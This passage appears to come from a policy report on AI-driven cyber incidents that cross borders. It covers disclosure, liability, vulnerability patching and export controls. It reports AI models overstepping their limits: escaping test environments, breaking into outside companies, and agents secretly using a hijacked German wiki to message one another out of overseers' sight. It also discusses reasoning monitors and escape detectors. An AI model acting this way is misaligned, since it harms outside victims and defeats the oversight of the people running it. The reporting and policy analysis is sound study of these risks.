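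Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). As in the earlier case, a mistake in Irregular's test environment had given the model internet access. CTV News carried a report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the internal systems of the company it broke into, which Meta did not name. A weakness at one supplier had led models from two competing developers to attack outsiders.

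On 4 August, a government tester, Britain's AISI, also reported that a model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. The model was Claude Mythos 5, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access for the test.

The clearest example of an American developer's models reaching into another country was the last to come to light. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for programmers and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Reuters reported that outside researchers discovered this in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company had kept quiet about the wiki for weeks.

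OpenAI replied that it had acted in good faith and that the wiki was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident, so it did not belong in the report on that incident. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Nobody has shown that the activity on the wiki caused measurable damage, but the delay weakens the claim that developers will promptly disclose such incidents on their own.

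### What the companies changed

OpenAI shut down the test and locked away the research model mainly responsible for the break-in, which it had never intended to release. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI says the work has caused significant costs and delays to its research.

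The company also set stricter requirements for continuing such work. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the models use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and staff let the test run after seeing suspicious activity.

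Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first found suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks and built a detector that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had run.

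Anthropic's own incidents began in an outside company's environment, so it also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt new practices. Testers should check before each test that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor its actions as they happen. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI's experience supports this advice, as 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved.

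Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report.

### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

Supporters of private measures can point to the Hugging Face case, in which the companies acted quickly and without orders from a regulator. Within ten days of the start of the break-in, the victim had stopped it, the two companies had worked out what had happened, and the public knew who was responsible. OpenAI also told the maker of the affected software about the flaws its models had exploited, so that the maker could protect its other users, including those abroad.

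OpenAI adds that the safeguards in its products would have caught the activity. If so, OpenAI failed to use existing protections in the laboratory, which is easier to correct than a lack of effective protections. The technical report offers some evidence for the claim, but it is less conclusive than the report's heading that the safeguards "would have detected" the incident.

OpenAI says the filters that screen customers' requests would have flagged the models' work as dangerous. But ExploitGym asks models to write exploits, so the filters would also flag a model that was doing the test honestly, which is why OpenAI had switched them off. The filters could have prevented the incident by blocking the test, but this does not show that they can recognise an escape.

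OpenAI also repeated the test using the instructions and software that surround models in Codex, its programming product. With these in place, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The report describes the experiments as preliminary, and some risk would remain when a company runs a test many times. If 1,000 runs would otherwise have attacked outsiders, up to ten might still do so.

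In Codex, a second model can review risky actions before they happen. OpenAI tried this reviewer on some records of the incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

OpenAI says its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this does not show how well the earlier ones would have worked. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had received one two weeks before the break-in.

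OpenAI's claim is plausible, but it rests on the company's own checks, partly made with hindsight. Anthropic likewise says its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did. The quality of those safeguards made no difference to Hugging Face, because the companies had removed them to measure what their models could do. During such tests, people outside the laboratory are protected only if the developer contains the models and responds when containment fails.

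### What developers have to report

A victim that has not noticed an attack depends on somebody else to report it. California law requires developers to report serious incidents, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that an incident like the one at Hugging Face may fall outside all three laws.

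The three laws define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

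ExploitGym was not designed to make models attack a real company, so that exception may not apply. But it is debatable whether the models deceived OpenAI or merely used every means they could find, and it is even harder to show that a break-in with limited damage greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that officials would often need the details of an incident to decide whether the company had to report it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that none of the incidents OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer triggered California's law.

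European law has a different gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that this duty begins only when a model goes on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in never went on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, was already on sale, so OpenAI could not argue that the whole incident fell outside the duty.

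A voluntary EU code that OpenAI has signed goes further, with duties that apply throughout a model's life, including before release, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it arrived. There is no obvious deadline for reporting an incident without measurable harm, which the wiki takeover seems to have been.

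Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed security, even if nobody has yet been harmed and the model is unreleased. They also want governments to warn vulnerable companies and share selected information with close allies. A country that is not a close ally could still receive no information. A rule meant to protect victims would need to make the developer notify the affected organisation directly, wherever it was.

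### Who pays when the victim is abroad

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. A prominent company can press such a demand in public, but a small clinic would probably need a legal right to compensation.

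The law is uncertain even in the case of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are both American. The main US computer-crime statute requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that no court has decided how to judge intent when a model breaks in without a person directing it. The developer would be the most obvious target of a civil claim. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees a possible gap in Britain's 1990 computer-crime law, because it is unclear when negligently or recklessly releasing such a system should be an offence.

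*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the further obstacles that a border adds. Suppose an American developer's model escapes during a test and wipes the records of a clinic in Peru. The clinic first needs a court with the authority to hear its case (jurisdiction). That court must then decide which country's law applies, and often chooses the law of the place where the harm occurred. Countries also differ in how much compensation they allow and how well their courts can handle such a case.

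Even if the clinic won in Peru, it might not collect any money. If the developer had no property there, the clinic would have to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. Suing in the United States from the start would avoid that step but could easily cost more than the clinic had lost.

Proving a claim is just as difficult. A claimant normally has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective, and that this caused the damage. Tran argues that AI makes each step harder because the systems are opaque and several companies may share responsibility. In Anthropic's case, a victim might have to establish whether Anthropic or Irregular was at fault, and two of the victims did not know they had been attacked.

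Tran takes possible remedies from fields such as nuclear energy and vaccination. Under strict liability, the clinic would have to show that the developer's model caused its loss, but not that the developer was careless. A related reform would presume that the system was defective unless the developer could prove otherwise. Liability channelling directs all claims to one party, such as the operator of a nuclear plant. Anthropic's victims could then claim from Anthropic and leave it to settle with Irregular.

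A pooled fund would reduce the need for lawsuits. Developers would pay into it in advance, and victims could apply for compensation without waiting for a court to divide the blame. This would help most with small losses, which are expensive to pursue abroad. Developers would also have a reason to watch one another's precautions, as American nuclear operators do.

Private insurance could cover some of these losses too. Tran considers it best suited to cases with identifiable victims and measurable damage, and an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face seems to qualify. Losses from an attack that disabled essential services in several countries would be much harder to insure and might require government money. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite risks that private companies create, especially when the technology, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

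None of these remedies solves the problem of authority by itself. Strict liability in American law would not bind a Chinese developer, and an international fund would need rival governments to agree on who pays. Tran considers the political barriers too high to propose a specific institution. A country could start alone by letting foreign victims claim compensation from its developers on the same terms as its citizens, though its companies would bear the cost.

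## Whether voluntary programmes get vulnerable software fixed across borders

A patch can prevent damage, while compensation comes only afterwards, if at all. Patching also doesn't require a court with authority over the developer. When a company in California helps to repair a widely used program, a clinic in Peru benefits as soon as it installs the new version. AI developers now search other people's software for flaws on a large scale. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a good way to judge the results, because the company publishes how many flaws its models find and how many the software's maintainers have fixed.

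### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic began the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, all of them American. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

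In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many were vendors whose software governments and companies around the world rely on. All had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

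This rule is a sensible way to protect many people through a few members. A vendor that repairs its product also protects customers abroad who have never heard of Glasswing. But the rule leaves out a regional hospital with 300,000 patients, however badly an attack would hurt them. It also tends to miss software that only a few organisations use, such as programs that banks in poorer countries buy from small local suppliers.

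Anthropic acknowledged that 200 members were far too few. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Access for members outside the United States also depended on the US government, which interrupted it that month.

Access has since widened. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their own code with the newer Mythos 5 through a product that returns findings and suggested patches but doesn't let them give the model other instructions. In October it opened three levels of access to security teams that pass its vetting. The lowest level is for defensive work and still has strong safeguards. The middle level is for teams that attack systems with the owner's permission. In a test reported in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), safeguards blocked 46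 of 50 tasks at the lowest level and none at the middle level. Glasswing's members moved to the top level, which has the fewest safeguards.

### From a suspected flaw to a patch

Organisations outside the programme gain most from Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, which they may be running without knowing it. The flaws Anthropic has published include a serious one in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. Anthropic could find that flaw without any of those ministries joining Glasswing.

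Anthropic reported on 22 May 2026 that Mythos Preview had examined more than 1,000 projects in these scans and found 23,019 possible flaws. The model estimated that 6,202 of them were of high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical.

About nine in ten of the assessed reports described a real flaw, and about six in ten described one as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic calculated that if the unassessed reports were similar, the scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This projection could be too high if reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

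Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had passed on 175 of the 530 without review because the maintainers had asked for everything. It knew of another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported.

Anthropic had privately reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to the maintainers of 281 projects, who had patched 97 of them. Coopersmith (2026) copied these totals from the company's public dashboard to a security mailing list the next day, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

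Anthropic offered three explanations for the small number of patches. Maintainers customarily get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Maintainers also had too much work already. Several told Anthropic they were short of people, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

The company also said that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, but that average can't include flaws that are still unpatched.

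Organisations fixed flaws much faster when they found them in their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers using a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. They could assign paid staff to the repairs, whereas an open-source project often has to wait until a volunteer has time.

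### The figures in November

The newest count is from 2 November 2026, when Anthropic last updated the dashboard:

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

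Maintainers had patched more than six times as many flaws as in May, but the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The 90-day allowance explains this backlog less well than it did in May, because it ran out in August for all flaws reported by May.

Some of those 4,500 reports are probably wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check. If half of the unchecked reports were mistaken, the patched share would rise to only about 18%.

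Unchecked reports can also waste maintainers' time. In October, Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a service for projects willing to receive results no person has reviewed. Anthropic recommends it only to projects that already keep up with their serious reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a free data-transfer tool that many other programs use, received 45 reports from the service and had published 34 of them by early November. He rejected 19 of those as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and still had nine to assess, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

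Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's analysis, is the programme's most persistent critic. He found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, only 15 of them new since September. He compared the 217 with all 37,966 findings and called the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh because most of the 37,966 are unchecked suspicions that no maintainer has received.

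The ledger may also lag behind the dashboard's total of 629, because Anthropic withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends. By custom, that can be about 45 days after a patch. The dashboard's total rose by 208 in the same two months. Even so, outsiders cannot check most of the patches Anthropic counts.

Garrity's criticism of the quality figures is stronger. Anthropic says 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, so it overstates how many reports lead to useful repairs. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) also compares severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

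He found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is a drawback of holding findings for review, although it also means the software's users were safe without Anthropic's help.

By Garrity's count, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he credits Anthropic with finding. He takes this as a sign that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. It could also mean that users installed the patches in time, or that nobody has noticed the attacks. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can repeat most of Garrity's counts.

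In October, Anthropic said that between April and July the programme's partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in software they maintain. This figure, the programme's largest, comes from a survey of some of the partners. Even if only a fraction of the flaws were serious, fixing them could protect far more people than the open-source scans have so far. But most of the partners' findings are private, so people who depend on their products cannot tell how many flaws remain.

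### A race between patches and rival models

Suppose maintainers and owners fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, and a restricted release gives them a head start of G months before rivals catch up. The share of flaws still open at that point is 2^(−G/h).

With a lead of six months, roughly what closed models have had over open-weight ones, the results are:

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws (h) | Share still open after 6 months |
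|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 71% |

When the rival model arrives, an organisation that fixes half its remaining flaws every month has few left, while one that takes a year to fix half still has most of them.

Anthropic's counts allow a rough estimate of h for open-source software. In May, 1,499 of the reported flaws had no patch. By November, maintainers had patched 532 more flaws. Suppose all 532 were among those 1,499, which is generous because Anthropic had reported thousands more flaws since May. Then 967 of them, or 65%, were still open after a little over five months. At that rate, it would take about eight and a half months to fix half of them, and 61% would still be open after six months.

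The true figure could be better if many of the reports were mistaken or if maintainers fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing. It could also be worse, because a flaw counts as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, and Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed it. If maintainers patch 39% of the flaws and half of users install each patch, the average user is protected against fewer than one in five.

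The formula also treats all flaws alike. Maintainers are likely to fix the most dangerous ones first, so the share of the danger that remains may be smaller than the share of flaws that remain, though an attacker needs only one flaw that still works.

### WeChat and PHP

Two cases from autumn 2026 show that whether vulnerable software gets fixed depends heavily on who has to install the fix. In both, Calif, a small American security company, used AI to find the flaws or build the attacks.

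In the first case, Calif's team took about two days to find a flaw in the part of the Chinese app WeChat that handles calls and write a working exploit, according to *“Zero-click” WeChat worm could hijack accounts and spread via a single call* (Zorz, 2026). After another week they had a worm that took over an account by calling it, even if the victim did not answer, and then called the victim's contacts. WeChat has more than a billion users, and Calif thought such a worm could reach millions of devices within hours.

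Calif warned WeChat's owner, Tencent, privately. Tencent released new versions of the app for iPhones and Android phones, which protected people who updated. It later blocked the exploit on its own servers, which protected people who had not updated. Calif described the worm publicly on 8 September but kept the technical details secret.

This was a best case for voluntary disclosure across a border. An American company protected users who were mostly Chinese, without either government having to negotiate. Tencent could complete the fix because it controlled the servers that all the accounts used.

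The second case concerned flaws in PHP, a free programming language behind some 70% of websites. The press called them PHP2Shell. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed the underlying bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 Calif used AI to build working exploits and reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language.

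The maintainers released patches on 21 October, but word of the flaw had already leaked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and says that mass activity followed soon after the release. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) names the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites.

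The feared mass break-ins did not happen in the following days. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but no mass exploitation. Security specialist Adrian Sanabria had seen no evidence of real breaches. He attributed this partly to luck. The flaws were very hard to exploit, the publicly available exploits did not seem to work, and the two companies with working ones had kept them private.

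An early November headline above an article by Ferreira (2026), *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as ravaging servers. The other accounts do not go that far, though some victims may not have noticed yet.

The PHP Foundation had no equivalent of Tencent's servers. It could publish a repaired version but could not install it on anyone's machine. Each website's owner had to install it or rely on a hosting company to do so. Many sites were running outdated versions of PHP, and upgrading an old site can break it. PHP is also built into home routers, storage devices and office equipment. Sanabria mentions 12-year-old routers, whose owners are unlikely to know that the devices contain PHP.

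When many owners must each install a patch, some systems stay vulnerable long after most are fixed. Suppose ten million servers need a patch and half of those still unpatched receive it each week, which would be very fast. After ten weeks, almost 10,000 would still be vulnerable. An attacker with an automated tool could try them all, regardless of who owned them or which country they were in.

Tencent could block the exploit before outsiders knew the flaw existed, but an open-source project reveals a flaw when it publishes the repair, and AI leaves owners little time to install it. Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a US research institute.

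Some companies can fix vulnerable software for many users at once. A hosting company can update thousands of websites in an evening, and a phone maker can install updates automatically. Voluntary disclosure works best when it reaches a company like that, but software running on old equipment in small organisations often has no such company to update it.

### When a warning must also go to the state

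Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies that supply software or network equipment in China to report any vulnerability they learn of in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if no patch is ready. Tencent would have had this duty once it confirmed Calif's warning about WeChat, but neither company has said whether the ministry received a report.

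A foreigner who privately warns a Chinese company about a flaw may therefore also be informing the Chinese state. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry's reports could reach organisations linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws. The rule gives Chinese agencies an opportunity to use companies' reports in attacks, but neither source showed that an agency had used a particular company's report this way.

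How much this matters depends on who uses the software. If the flaw is in WeChat's own code, the people most exposed while Tencent repairs it are in China. But a Chinese agency could learn of a flaw in a free library that Tencent shares with companies elsewhere before a hospital in Kenya can patch it. An American developer reporting thousands of flaws found by AI would have to consider this whenever the companies it needed to warn included a Chinese one.

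The rules also bar Chinese researchers from sharing unpublished details of a flaw with organisations or people abroad, other than the company that makes the product. That works when the product has one maker. But when the flaw is in a shared library, the people coordinating the repair may want to warn dozens of companies in advance, and a researcher in China could not help them do it.

Alibaba's experience shows why a Chinese company might hesitate to report a flaw abroad even when the rules allow it. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a critical flaw in Log4j, a free software library used in a huge number of products, and told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it helped users everywhere. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told it promptly,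 although the rules only encourage researchers to report flaws in other people's products to it.

According to the news site TNW (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required companies to report flaws since 11 September 2026. But under that law, companies report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and have 24 hours to send a first warning. The Chinese duty also covers flaws that only the finder and the maker know about, which are the most valuable to an intelligence service.

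Chinese and American companies can still help each other under these rules, as Calif and Tencent did. It is probably safest to warn the company that can fix the flaw fastest and to keep the time between warning and repair as short as possible. Two days may be enough time to change a server, but it is rarely enough to patch a library and everything built on it.

### Whether the real weakness is repair

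Many security specialists think the decisive weakness lies with the people who own and maintain software, and with essential services that cannot afford to maintain theirs, so they consider the focus on AI developers misplaced. Even if a developer secured its model perfectly and a government regulated that developer strictly, hospital servers could still go without updates. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* welcome faster discovery of flaws but expect repair to remain the bottleneck.

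Anthropic found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. PHP's small team of maintainers had known about one of its bugs for two years. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, security reports to curl had doubled in a year, and both open-source maintainers and companies were near the limit of what they could handle. Companies with paid staff are often slow too. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that, according to the credit-rating company Moody's, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

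The formula for the patching race gives this view some mathematical support. The share of flaws still open depends only on the ratio of the lead, G, to the repair time, h, so halving the repair time reduces that share as much as doubling the lead. If h is 12 months and G is six, 71% of the flaws are open when rivals catch up. Either cutting h to six months or extending G to 12 would reduce that to 50%. A developer acting alone has little power to extend its lead, because the lead depends on its competitors. More maintainers and better-funded technicians would shorten repairs whatever those competitors did.

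Faster repair would also protect people from attackers who use no AI, or who use a model whose developer ignores every voluntary agreement. That makes it a more dependable way to reduce total exposure than any one company's restraint.

But the PHP case also shows why AI developers cannot leave the matter to maintainers. Leaving the bug alone was defensible in 2024, when nobody could exploit it, but became dangerous once AI helped someone build an exploit. Most large projects have lists of old bugs that they judged harmless in the same way, and each improvement in the models may make some of them urgent to fix. AI developers also add to maintainers' work when they send reports that a volunteer must read and reject.

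AI companies can also reduce the work for maintainers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle. The company could also supply a tested patch with each report. AI can write the patches, but The Hacker News cites work by two security companies, 1Password and Veracode, showing that such patches can introduce new risks, so someone who knows the code still has to review them.

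That person's time costs money, but AI developers have mostly offered credits for using their models. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million for open-source security, all of it in Claude credits. Credits can pay for scanning and drafting patches, but not for a volunteer's living expenses. Anthropic did give $4 million in cash in April. Divided equally among the 680 projects that have received its reports, that would be about $5,900 each, enough to pay a good programmer for perhaps two weeks.

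Paying maintainers would still not protect systems whose owners never install the patches. A town's water utility may need a technician, a replacement for a controller whose maker has gone out of business, and permission to switch off the pumps during the work. A longer head start for defenders or a faster patch does not help when equipment can no longer receive updates. The owner has to replace it or take it off the internet.

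## Whether governments can supply what companies cannot

An AI company could offer to pay for a water utility's new controller, but only a government could order the utility to install it. Governments can also impose rules on developers that refuse to join a voluntary scheme, require them to report accidents, prosecute attackers, share secret intelligence and negotiate with rival states. How much these powers help people abroad depends on whether governments use them, and for whose benefit.

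The power to compel reports matters because developers have safety information that officials lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that only the companies know what safety problems arose while they were building a model and how it performed in internal tests, and that much of this stays secret unless the law requires disclosure.

Attackers can escape prosecution if the country they live in will not hand them over. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the 2017 NotPetya attack and others. Russia has not handed them over. Charges can keep a suspect from travelling, but these came too late to help customers of Maersk, a shipping company that NotPetya disrupted.

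### The order to cut off foreigners

The most drastic use of state power over a frontier model came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of the restricted Mythos 5 with extra cybersecurity safeguards, three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff.

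Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for everyone. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it had no other way to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available.

The department said it acted because of the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would get hold of the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the model to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them.

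Anthropic disputed how serious this was. The letter gave no details, but the company believed the order rested on one technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic examined, the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any trick. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had helped Anthropic attack the model's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards are meant to block.

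The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and their foreign employees could use the model too. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

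The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Anthropic had added more safeguards. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions the company also accepted: it would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

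### A correction or a new harm

One reading of these events is that the state corrected a weak private safeguard. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the company was making a judgement when it decided Fable 5 was safe enough to release, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. If that judgement had been wrong, hospitals and ministries in many countries could have been harmed. The order led to added safeguards within three weeks and turned some of Anthropic's voluntary practices into conditions. Its breadth is also defensible, because a Russian officer with an account in Germany could easily evade a ban that covered only Russia and China.

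On the other reading, the state created a cross-border harm of its own. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Anthropic had been opening Project Glasswing to foreign members that same month. Americans regained access to Mythos 5 first. The order treated a German hospital's security team and Russian military intelligence alike, because both were foreign. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on those grounds.

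There are also reasons to doubt that the danger fully explained the controls. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Miami Herald reported. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). That standard did not include the interests of organizations in other countries, such as a clinic in Peru.

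The published facts better support the second reading. If GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, attackers were hindered little when Fable 5 became unavailable, while defenders lost a tool they had planned to use. But most of these facts come from Anthropic, and the government has not published its evidence. The conditions Sobhan lists also do not show whether Fable 5 was harder to misuse in July than in June.

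The immediate harm was probably small. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and nobody has shown that it led to a break-in abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that poor basic security, which has little to do with access to the best models, still explains most successful intrusions. The lasting effect is on planning. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to withdraw a model a "kill switch", and a foreign bank whose defences depend on one now has to plan for losing it, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

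The legal basis was also new. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

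Controls on foreign customers would not have prevented the next serious incident either. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's own tests. Woodward and Rogoyski use that case to argue that regulators pay too much attention to the terms on which companies release models and too little to how companies contain them.

### What the laws require

The June order applied to one company, but a law applies to every company that fits its definitions. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main state laws in the United States. The table compares these laws with the European rules and President Trump's executive order of 2 June.

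| Rule | Who is bound | Main security and reporting duties | Does harm abroad count? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In principle, since the definition of harm names no place | Since January 2026 |
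| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | As in California | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | As in California | From the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, wherever they are based | Test models, reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and its hardware, report serious incidents without undue delay | Partly: the definition of an incident names no place, but the duty to reduce risks concerns the EU | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
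| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No company | Invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release to trusted partners | No duty at home or abroad | Since June 2026 |

The definitions may cover harm to foreign victims. California's, for example, could cover an attack with an American model that caused over $1 billion of damage in Brazil as readily as one in Los Angeles. But the break-ins of summer 2026 all fell short of California's thresholds. The reports also go to American or European officials, and none of the five rules requires the developer to warn a victim abroad.

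New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The larger EU fine gives a company more reason to file an embarrassing report on time. Both New York and the EU would find it harder to collect from a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights and has no office or property within their reach.

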